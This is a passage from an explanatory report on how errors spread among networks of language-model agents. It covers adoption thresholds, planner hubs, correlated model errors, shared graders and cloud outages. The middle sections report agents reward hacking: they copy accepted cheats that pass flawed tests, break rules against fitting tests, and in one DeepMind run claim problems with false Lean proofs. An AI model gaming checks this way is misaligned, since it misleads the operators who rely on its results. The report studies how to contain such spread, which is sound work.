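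In networks with one-way links, only incoming links count towards an agent's threshold, as *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* sets out. A planner that instructs 30 workers but reads a single summary of their reports has one incoming link ($k = 1$), so under a fraction threshold one bad summary is enough to make it adopt the error.

### What one immune contact can block

Suppose one of an agent's $k$ contacts is immune. Even if all the others adopt the error, the fraction that the agent sees can't exceed $(k-1)/k$. The immune contact therefore blocks adoption by itself only if

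$$\phi > \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

In the 30-worker example, each worker reads the planner and $d$ other workers, so $k = d + 1$.

| Other workers each worker reads ($d$) | Contacts ($k$) | Threshold above which an immune planner is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 29 | 30 | 97% |

In a pure star, where workers are connected only through the planner, an immune planner always stops errors from spreading between workers. If each worker also reads a few other workers, an immune planner stops the spread only when workers are very hard to persuade. Under a count threshold, where a worker adopts an error after a set number of its contacts have, that number would have to include all of its contacts.

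But this is the worst case, in which everyone else already holds the error. Long before that point, a correct hub lowers the fraction of adopters that each of its neighbours sees. For example, a worker might read the planner and four peers, and adopt the error when at least two of the five hold it. Suppose each peer independently has a 10% chance of holding the error. If the planner holds it too, one wrong peer is enough, and the worker has a 34% chance of adopting it. That chance falls to 5% if the planner is correct, because two peers must then be wrong. The planner has this effect on all 30 workers at once.

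Immunity helps only after the point at which an ordinary planner would have adopted the error. Until then, an ordinary planner is also correct, so it lowers the fraction of a worker's neighbors that are wrong by just as much. Immunity therefore helps most when a hub would adopt the error early, as hubs do under a count threshold. Under a fraction threshold, the planner in the example would not adopt the error until 12 workers were wrong, and by then much of the damage would be done.

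### How groups spread an error without a hub

Suppose the 30 workers sit in a ring and each reads the two nearest workers on either side, plus the planner. A worker adopts when two of its five contacts hold the error. If two adjacent workers start with the error, the workers on either side of them each see two adopters and adopt in the next round. Their own neighbours then see two adopters as well, and the error moves around the ring. How long it takes to reach all 30 workers depends on the planner:

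| Planner | Rounds until all 30 workers hold the error |
|---|---|
| Adopts after 2 workers have | 8 |
| Adopts after 12 workers have | 10 |
| Immune | 14 |

When workers read their neighbours in a ring, making the planner immune slows the error but doesn't stop it. If each worker instead reads four randomly chosen peers, then in about two cases out of three no worker reads both of the agents that start with the error, so it can't spread directly among the workers. A planner that adopts the error after two workers have would still spread it, because every worker then needs only one more wrong contact. Making that planner immune can prevent the whole cascade. A planner that needs 12 wrong workers would never adopt the error in those cases, so making it immune changes nothing.

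Centola and Macy found that long ties, which connect distant parts of a network, can impede spreading as thresholds rise. Spreading then depends on the width of the bridge between two groups, which is roughly the number of links between them. *Complex contagions (2022)* explains that strong ties tend to form wide bridges because they are clustered. A team of agents that all read each other's files has the same clustering. But if a single worker connects two teams of ten, an agent in the other team reads files from nine correct teammates and one wrong outsider. Under simple contagion, an error could cross that link, which is the only route between the teams, but with a threshold of two fifths it can't.

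Real agents don't follow thresholds exactly, and a little randomness can reverse the effect of long ties. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions (2018)* concludes that long ties speed up spreading if nodes sometimes adopt below their threshold. An error that crosses a narrow bridge by chance can start a new cluster on the other side. Over a long run, narrow bridges between teams therefore protect less than they would if agents followed thresholds exactly.

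### Adoption curves measured on language models

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how the number of supporters affects whether a model adopts a claim. They gave the model a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim. The model answered with one word, and they read the probability of adoption directly from the model instead of sampling many answers. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, and repeated the Qwen test with claims about commuting times.

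The adoption curves were S-shaped. The first few supporters changed little, the next few raised the probability steeply, and then the curve levelled off. The number of supporters needed to bring it to 50% depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Claim | Mistral-7B, temperature | Qwen2.5-3B, commuting time |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible (22°C, or 35 minutes) | 2.1 of 10 | 3.3 of 10 |
| Borderline (35°C, or 3 hours) | 5.2 of 10 | 3.6 of 10 |
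| Implausible (45°C, or 6 hours) | 9.9 of 10 | 7.1 of 10 |

If one of an agent's ten contacts is immune, the other nine can still adopt the error, which is enough to make the agent adopt it too in every case except Mistral's implausible temperature. Harmful errors are usually plausible, so they would be among those that need the fewest supporters.

The number of supporters an agent needed also depended on who they were. Qwen agents needed three supporters to adopt a plausible temperature if the supporters were professional meteorologists, and 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. Agents might also give more weight to a planner's instructions, in which case counting the planner as one contact among many understates its influence. The agent's own instructions could override these effects. Qwen agents told to be highly sceptical and independent never adopted a claim, however plausible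 it was or however many peers accepted it, while those told to be credulous adopted it after a single peer had.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then simulated 30 agents with six contacts each, querying the model for each decision. About four agents started with the claim, a temperature of 36°C, which spread in some runs and not in others. It reached an average of 67% of the agents in a ring where neighbours shared many contacts, and 43% in a random network. With Mistral, the figures were 83% and 65%. Every agent in the ring has the same number of contacts, so the claim spread further in the network that had no hub to protect.

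These simulations can't show whether the threshold is a count or a fraction of peers. The measured prompts always mentioned ten peers, and the researchers assumed a fraction when they converted each agent's actual contacts into a number out of ten.

### Thresholds of agents with many contacts

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, varied the number of contacts directly. They told a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. For each of four posts, they tested 147 different numbers of contacts, up to 155, and asked the model 200 times for each possible number of supporters.

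Neither rule fitted. The fraction needed to make sharing more likely than not fell as the number of contacts grew, while the count rose:

| Contacts | Threshold as a fraction | Threshold as a count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | about 12–18 |

If the required fraction had been the same as for an agent with 20 contacts, an agent with 152 contacts would have tipped only after 43 to 52 of them had. So hubs tip far more easily than they would if the threshold were a fixed fraction of contacts, though less easily than if it were a fixed number. A planner with 30 contacts would tip after about seven to ten of them had.

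In a cascade, hubs may tip earlier still. An agent in the simulations reconsidered every time another contact shared the post, and a hub gets many such chances. If $f(m,k)$ is the probability of sharing when $m$ of $k$ contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has shared by that point is

$$1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(m',k)\bigr).$$

An agent with a 5% chance of adopting an error at each of ten steps has about a 40% chance of adopting it by the end. Risk could build up in the same way for an agent that rereads a shared project file whenever someone changes it.

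These results strengthen the case for protecting hubs, because making a hub immune makes a difference when it would otherwise adopt the error early. In Baumann and Starnini's theory, the hubs' responses also affect the final outcome most on uneven networks, and they suggest starting audits with the hubs. But they didn't simulate a protected hub, and reposting a claim for engagement is a looser standard for adoption than relying on it in one's work.

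The kind of contagion could depend on the post. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. For the other three posts, the figure was at most 23%. The same model can therefore spread one message almost like a simple contagion but need repeated exposure to spread another, so an operator can't apply one measured threshold to every error.

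### Are agents easier to persuade than people?

The evidence on hubs among people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite studies in which the threshold fraction of Skype users didn't appear to depend on how many contacts they had, while highly connected Twitter users were less likely to share any given message because they had more messages to attend to.

Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, found that five language models all had lower adoption thresholds than people in two choice experiments. About 280 people had taken part in each original experiment, choosing between energy policies in one and messaging apps in the other. One of the listed features was the percentage of peers who had already chosen each option. The models received the same tasks, along with the original participants' personal details.

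For the energy policies, peer support accounted for 13% of the influence on people's choices and 51% of the influence on GPT-3.5's. Its share was 24% to 32% for DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini models and 12% for GPT-5 mini, although GPT-5 mini still responded more strongly than people did to a given change in peer support. In simulations on real social networks, replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied the number who switched to a new app by 2.2.

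Lower thresholds make complex contagion more like simple contagion. At a threshold of 20%, an agent with five contacts adopts an error once one of them has. The results from simple contagion then apply fairly well to ordinary workers, though perhaps not to a planner that reads output from 30 of them.

### Agents that never change their answer

Agents that always repeat one answer can also show whether hubs matter when adoption takes repeated exposure. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a game in which pairs choose between two words and try to match. Each agent's choice depended on its last five interactions. The researchers took the rules for these choices from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Once all the agents had agreed on one word, the researchers made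 some of them always choose the other and measured how many it took to convert the rest.

| Position of the fixed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

These are medians, and results differed widely between models and words. On the uneven network, the median for random placement ranged from 0.1% for Llama, when the fixed agents used its preferred word, to 37% for QwQ-32B, when they used its less preferred word. But the order of the three positions was the same in every case.

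A rough calculation from the degree distributions explains the medians. In the uneven network, the best-connected 3% of agents hold about 16% of all link ends, as do the least-connected 35%. In the nearly even network, the figure is about 13% for all three positions. The effect of fixing agents seems to depend on the share of interactions that involve a fixed agent, and hubs take part in more interactions.

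The study treats hubs as a point of attack, but an immune planner that keeps stating the right answer is also an agent whose answer never changes. In the 30-worker example, the planner holds a fraction $1/(d+2)$ of the link ends, which is 25% at $d = 2$, 17% at $d = 4$ and 12.5% at $d = 6$. If the same rule held in such a small system, the planner could correct an established error at $d = 2$, would be borderline at $d = 4$, and would probably fail at $d = 6$. The analogy is loose, because neither word in the game was true or false, and agents gained by agreeing.

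Truth-telling agents had much less influence in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026). Dhayalkar measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) revised their confidence in a claim after hearing one peer's opinion, then used the results to simulate 10,000 agents. Fixing 10% of the agents at 95% confidence in the truth moved average confidence by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it often prevented consensus. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero.

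Protecting a hub can't do much against a bias that every agent shares. Here, the models tended to drift up or down in confidence with each exchange, whatever their peers thought. For four of the eight models, populations ended up believing false claims on every kind of network. In smaller groups of 12 real agents, changing the network layout moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, but changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

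Dhayalkar's simulations varied the number of fixed agents but not their position, so they don't rule out an advantage for hubs. Each agent also heard from just one randomly chosen neighbour per round, so it never saw several supporters at once.

### Cheating after one example

The most detailed experiments with recent models suggest that one example can be enough for an agent to adopt an error. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code to fit specific tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer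 the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

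Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| OpenAI model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Under complex contagion, later examples should add more than the first. The first example added 41 to 77 percentage points and the next two together added 4 to 10, which looks much more like simple contagion. The later increase could have been small for gpt-5.6-luna because it had hardly any room left to rise, but gpt-5.6-terra had plenty of room.

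The results probably differ from those for the temperature claims because of what the agents received. An agent that sees a count of supporters learns only that others agree, while one that sees a cheat in the record also learns how to pass the test, and the label suggests that passing this way is allowed. Errors that arrive as code, files or instructions may therefore spread after one contact even if opinions need several. Xie and colleagues can't determine from their fitted epidemic model whether one contact is enough, because they compared two formulas for simple contagion and no threshold model.

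Choosing a resistant model can also work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance may depend on the task and the version.

### Rejecting a cheat is weak protection

One way to protect a hub is to have it review work and reject what breaks the rules. Vaid tested this with an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the workers who saw them cheated anyway. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that carried an automatic "rejected" label. A note saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

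The reviewer's judgement was almost perfect, so a more accurate hub would hardly have helped. Workers could still read the cheat in the shared record. Xie and colleagues found something similar when their checking layer flagged false claims without blocking them. Removing rejected work from the record might work better, but Vaid didn't test that.

Open warnings were more effective. In one experiment, each agent saw unlabelled code from six teammates, one of whom had cheated. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, so one wrong contact among six was enough for most of them. When one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 cheated. With two warnings, 2 of 80 did.

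It wasn't enough for the honest agents to be correct. Agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, while none of those who saw an empty record cheated. The position of the warning also mattered. A note in the record above an honest agent's code barely reduced copying, from 81 of 84 agents to 78. In a threshold model, all these honest contacts would count the same. A planner that quietly refuses to adopt an error may therefore protect its workers far less than one that tells them about it.

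### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One agent in each network always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. In some networks an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, and in others the links were random. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

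Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap probably overstates contagion somewhat, because Vaid controlled where the original cheater was placed but not which other agents began to cheat, and some did so before any neighbour had. In a network with 191 ordinary agents, 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Most of the early cheating must have started elsewhere, perhaps because agents saw honest code failing the test.

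The 44% figure also combines agents with one cheating neighbour and agents with several, so it alone doesn't show that one was enough. The experiment with six teammates is better evidence that one was enough. Complex contagion predicts more spread in clustered networks than in random ones, but cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones. Vaid warns, however, that the design had little power to detect a difference.

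Every agent had six neighbours, so none of these networks had a hub. Cheating still spread widely, but the results do not show what protecting a hub would achieve. Warnings from the 64 honest agents, a quarter of the total, held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. A planner could send the same warning to everyone, but nobody has tested whether a warning from a single source would work as well.

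### When does protection have to be in place?

Protection works much better before agents have agreed on an error. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this by adding agents that permanently believed a claim, up to 40% of the group, and then gradually removing them. The other agents could now abandon the claim as well as adopt it. An implausible claim took hold only when a substantial share of the group permanently believed it, but once the whole group believed it, the other agents kept believing it even after the permanent believers were removed. In the model of Abedini and colleagues, by contrast, agents with some attachment to their first view would drift back towards it.

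The threshold rule explains why an error can persist after the planner is corrected. If every agent holds the error and only the planner is corrected, a worker with five contacts, including the planner, still has four that share its belief. The worker will keep the error unless it needs more than 80% of its contacts to agree. The experiment probably exaggerates how permanent this is, because the agents had no way to check the claim and received no evidence against it. A coding agent whose installation failed would have a reason to reconsider that didn't depend on its peers.

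The timing of warnings mattered in Vaid's setting, where agents did have such evidence. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. An automated check that approves bad work can therefore undo most of the benefit of a later warning. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

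Xie and colleagues found that late correction also leaves more work to repair. If protection comes too late, restarting agents may work better than correcting the hub. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw an accepted cheat and then received a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On the second problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. A restart would help less if the error had reached a shared file, because the new agent would read it there.

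## What if a shared component fails for every agent at once?

When agents depend on one flawed model, tool or checker, they can all fail without passing errors to each other. Making the planner immune to errors then helps very little, because the errors don't need to pass through it. Tests on hundreds of language models show that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, though researchers disagree about whether the models share flaws or some questions are just hard. Outages are a separate problem, because when a hub stops working, its load moves to other components and can overload them.

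### Three checkers with one blind spot

Suppose three checkers review every piece of work and each misses 10% of errors. An error gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of errors get through. If all three run on the same model and miss exactly the same errors, 10% get through, because the second and third checkers catch nothing that the first misses.

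Real checkers probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Suppose a shared blind spot hides 4% of errors from all three checkers, and each independently misses 6.25% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but about 4.0% of errors get past all three, 40 times as many as with independent checkers. Testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal this, because each would catch 90% of errors either way.

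The same applies to the 30 workers. Suppose each has a 10% chance of writing "pandas-v2" in a given task. If they err independently, three workers are wrong on average, and the chance that 16 or more are wrong is below one in 100 million. If the mistake comes from how their shared base model reacts to the task, the average is still three, but all 30 are wrong in 10% of tasks and none are wrong in the rest.

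An immune planner reduces the number of wrong agents in those tasks from 31 to 30. The criterion for early growth does not apply here because this error starts in nearly every agent.

The planner could still reject the workers' reports, but if it runs on the same base model, it probably shares the flaw, and it receives 30 reports that agree. Looking up the package in an official index would avoid this problem.

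### How often do different models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
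|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face set and 2 on HELM. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any link between the models.

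Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But shared errors did distort grading when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A strong planner that reviews weaker workers could overrate them in the same way.

A common way to reduce errors is to let several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes carry about as much information as

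$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, 31 judges would be worth 2.4, and no number of them could exceed 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, barely above the best single judge at 71.8%.

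These items were harder than most routine work because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. Kohli also counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Unanimous models are probably right more often than this on ordinary tasks, but their agreement is still much weaker evidence than it looks.

Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two answers from the same small model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. By the formula above, averaging answers from any number of different models would be equivalent to at most about 1.7 independent estimates, and averaging repeated answers from one model to at most 1.1. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate these correlations somewhat. Models from the same family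 did not clearly have more similar errors than other models, so using models from several suppliers doesn't guarantee different errors.

An average correlation can also hide where another check would help. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an extra vote matters only where it can change the result. One more source of evidence could decide the result when nine judges split five to four, but one more vote can't overturn a wrong answer that all nine agree on.

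### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Models can fail together without sharing a flaw. Suppose three models check for errors. All three catch the 80% of errors that are easy to spot, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing any other error. Each model then misses 10% of all errors, and all three miss $0.2 \times 0.5^3$, or 2.5%. That is 25 times the 0.1% expected if every error were equally hard to spot.

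Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. They fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, then measured how much agreement between language models remained unexplained. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

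An independent study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), found much the same on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models, after allowing for chance, was 0.50. After also allowing for question difficulty, the median remaining correlation was about zero. In a separate test of ten models on new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.07 remained between models from different families.

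However, these analyses estimate a question's difficulty from the answers of the same models. If all the models share a false belief, they all fail the question, and the analysis counts it as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this problem in their own analysis. When they fitted their model to OpenAI's language models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, but correlation among them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, and concluded that the data can't show which explanation is right.

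Kohli measured each item's difficulty independently of the models, by how much people disagreed about it. This measure explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14% with a finer division of the items. This favours shared flaws as the explanation, but questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for language models.

For someone who wants to know how often three checkers fail together, the cause makes no difference. It matters a great deal for what to do next:

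| Why the checkers miss the same errors | All of 3 checkers miss | All of 10 checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| No relation (independent) | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Some errors are harder to spot | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| Shared blind spot | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Identical checkers | 10% | 10% |

Adding checkers helps with hard errors if each new checker has a fair chance of spotting them, but not if every checker has the same blind spot. An error that every language model finds hard is in practice such a blind spot, even if a person or a simple test program would catch it at once.

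A bad input can also make different models fail together. In one of Zinner's tests, a severe conflict between instructions raised the rate of joint failure by a factor of 4.3. Tests in which models received the same wrong evidence were mostly inconclusive.

### The argument about algorithmic monoculture

Economists and philosophers have discussed a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one pest can destroy a whole crop if all the plants are the same kind. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure. If everyone adopts the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each of them individually.

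Another worry is that the same people could be misjudged everywhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a bottleneck, because someone whom the common algorithm misjudges has no other way through. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of that 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any good method would reject.

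Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the important outcome is who gets a job, and the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose two firms each hire a different one of three candidates. If the firms share one randomly chosen ranking, a given candidate gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own random ranking, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one third either way.

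Their reply doesn't apply to teams of agents. When one candidate loses a job, another gets it, so a bad ranking changes which candidates lose but not how many. In a team of agents, any number can be wrong, and a flaw in the base model can affect all 30 workers.

Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously, that a single algorithm wastes information that several different ones would provide. They answer that combining the algorithms into a single ensemble could do at least as well, although they doubt this is always practical. Kohli's results suggest that combining current language models recovers only a little extra information.

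Hedden and Raghavan also say that monoculture makes some faults easier to find and correct, because the outcomes trace back to one algorithm. This advantage applies to agents too. If 30 workers share a flawed model, the operator can fix them all by replacing it once, provided somebody notices the flaw.

### A hundred agents, one grader and one library

In September 2026, six Google DeepMind researchers published a case study in which two shared components failed together. A grading program accepted bad work, and a library distributed it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. Each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof passed the grading program, and the system copied every accepted proof into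 the library, which all the agents could read.

In the first hour, the agents produced valid proofs of 37 conjectures. Then one agent found a flaw that made the grader accept files that didn't prove the conjecture. Other agents studied those files in the library and copied the method. Within half an hour, the grader had accepted false proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

Nine agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and five refused at first but joined in later. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. Only 14% of the agents adopted the cheat, which would not count as a cascade if the threshold were half the system. But the cheat still ruined every remaining problem for all 100 agents, including the 62 that kept working on honest proofs. When an error passes through a shared checker, counting the agents that adopt it can badly understate the damage.

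More agents objected to the cheating than took part in it, but they couldn't stop it. Some audited the library and warned other agents, and one reported the flaw in detail. Others refused to take part or asked the organisers to reopen the problems. Their complaints went to an address that nobody read during the run, and they had no power to withdraw a proof or change the grader. In Vaid's experiments, warnings reduced copying because each agent could decide whether to cheat, but in this run a few agents that ignored the warnings could claim all the problems.

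A sound grader would have rejected the first false proof, so the library would have had no false proofs to distribute and the 34 problems would have stayed open for agents to solve honestly. Agents could still have described the method in messages, but using it would have gained them no credit. One of the late joiners had seen others cheat without punishment and concluded that the rule against cheating was a bluff. Seeing false proofs rejected might have kept it from cheating.

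Fixing only the library would have done less, because the agent that found the flaw could have kept claiming problems alone, though probably more slowly than 14 agents together. Fixing the grader would have dealt with both the bad verdicts and the spread. This case therefore strongly supports protecting a hub when that hub is the checker.

The DeepMind researchers argue that repairing the grader would not be enough, because patching flaws becomes a chase in which cheating agents are faster and more persistent. They recommend rules and graduated penalties that the agents help to set. The cheating also appeared in other, independent runs. Mathematical proofs are unusually well suited to a sound checker because software can verify every step, but no such checker exists for a market analysis or a design document.

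### When the load of a failed hub moves elsewhere

A component can also fail because others have stopped. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled this in 2002 for power grids and the Internet. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load $L_j$ is the number of these paths that run through it, and its capacity is

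$$C_j = (1+\alpha)L_j,$$

so $\alpha$ is its spare capacity as a fraction of its normal load. When a node fails, the traffic finds new paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too, and the traffic moves again.

In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where some nodes had many more connections than others, removing one node at random made little difference. When every node had 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, removing such a node shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. Networks in which every node had the same number of connections had no cascade, even with 5% spare capacity.

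These results support protecting hubs, because a large cascade started only when a heavily loaded node failed. But a node's load doesn't always match its number of links. On a map of the power grid in the western United States, removing a node with the highest load cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, while removing the nodes with the most links set off no large cascade. In a full mesh of agents, the planner has the same number of links as a worker but may have far more work.

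Protecting a hub from overload means giving it spare capacity, and extra checks use up that capacity. If a planner runs at 80% of capacity and checks add 30% to its workload, its load rises to 104% of capacity.

For agents, the most likely route to such a cascade is a switch to a backup model. Suppose three model services handle these loads, each with 20% spare capacity:

| Service | Normal requests per second | Capacity | Load after A fails |
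|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 720 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 360 | 600 |
| C | 300 | 360 | 600 |

If A fails and its users split evenly between B and C, B and C must each refuse 240 requests per second. If the agents retry refused requests a second later, B and C each receive 840 requests in the next second and 1,080 in the second after that. If B crashed instead of refusing requests, all 1,200 requests per second would go to C.

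In general, if the failed service carried a fraction $f$ of the total load and the others share it in proportion to their size, they need spare capacity of at least

$$\alpha = \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

If the remaining services take over a failed service's work, their load rises by 100% if the failed service carried half the total, but by only 11% if it carried a tenth. A backup that passed every test with a few agents can therefore fail when all of them switch to it. Agents may be more likely than people to overload a backup, because software with the same fallback rule can switch within the same second.

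### Outages of shared providers

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage in six years. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors the Internet, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. (Most of the remote tool servers that Sohail reached also ran on Cloudflare.)

In its account of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) says a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. The company sent the file to every machine in its network, as it did every few minutes. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software crashed. An older version, which Cloudflare was running alongside the new one, kept working but rated all visitors as bots, so some customers blocked real people.

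Having many machines gave no protection because they all received the same file. The file was part of a security check in the path of all traffic, so a protective measure became a shared cause of failure. Most traffic recovered after about three hours, when Cloudflare restored an earlier version of the file. A backlog of login attempts and retries then overloaded its customer dashboard for another 50 minutes.

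The causes of a later incident are less clear. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error.

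Claude and Grok may have shared a data centre. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. If that was the centre that failed, a system that used Grok as a backup for Claude would have had both models in the same building. Xinhua notes that public information doesn't confirm a common cause.

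Overload could also link outages at different services. ITPro mentions speculation that people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news site, found no verified evidence for this, and OpenAI's routing error would be enough to explain the outage. However, Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that an influx of people leaving ChatGPT contributed to a Claude outage in March 2026. On another occasion, when ChatGPT failed, Claude and Gemini had only small rises in traffic and mostly stayed up, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*.

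A failure at a Google data centre in London on 20 October 2026 is better documented and clearly involved both a common cause and overload. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an underground cable fault cut the site's only active power feed while a second feed was disconnected for repairs. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have started the generators. Both ran the same faulty logic and read the same sensors, which still detected voltage on the disconnected feed. Neither started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

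The computing zone in that building went down, and its work moved automatically to two neighbouring zones that still had power. The sudden demand used up their spare capacity, causing delays and errors across the region. Some customers tried to switch but failed because there was no room. The disruption lasted just over six hours. A third controller with the same logic and sensors would not have prevented it.

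## What does hardening cost when hubs also supply the capability?

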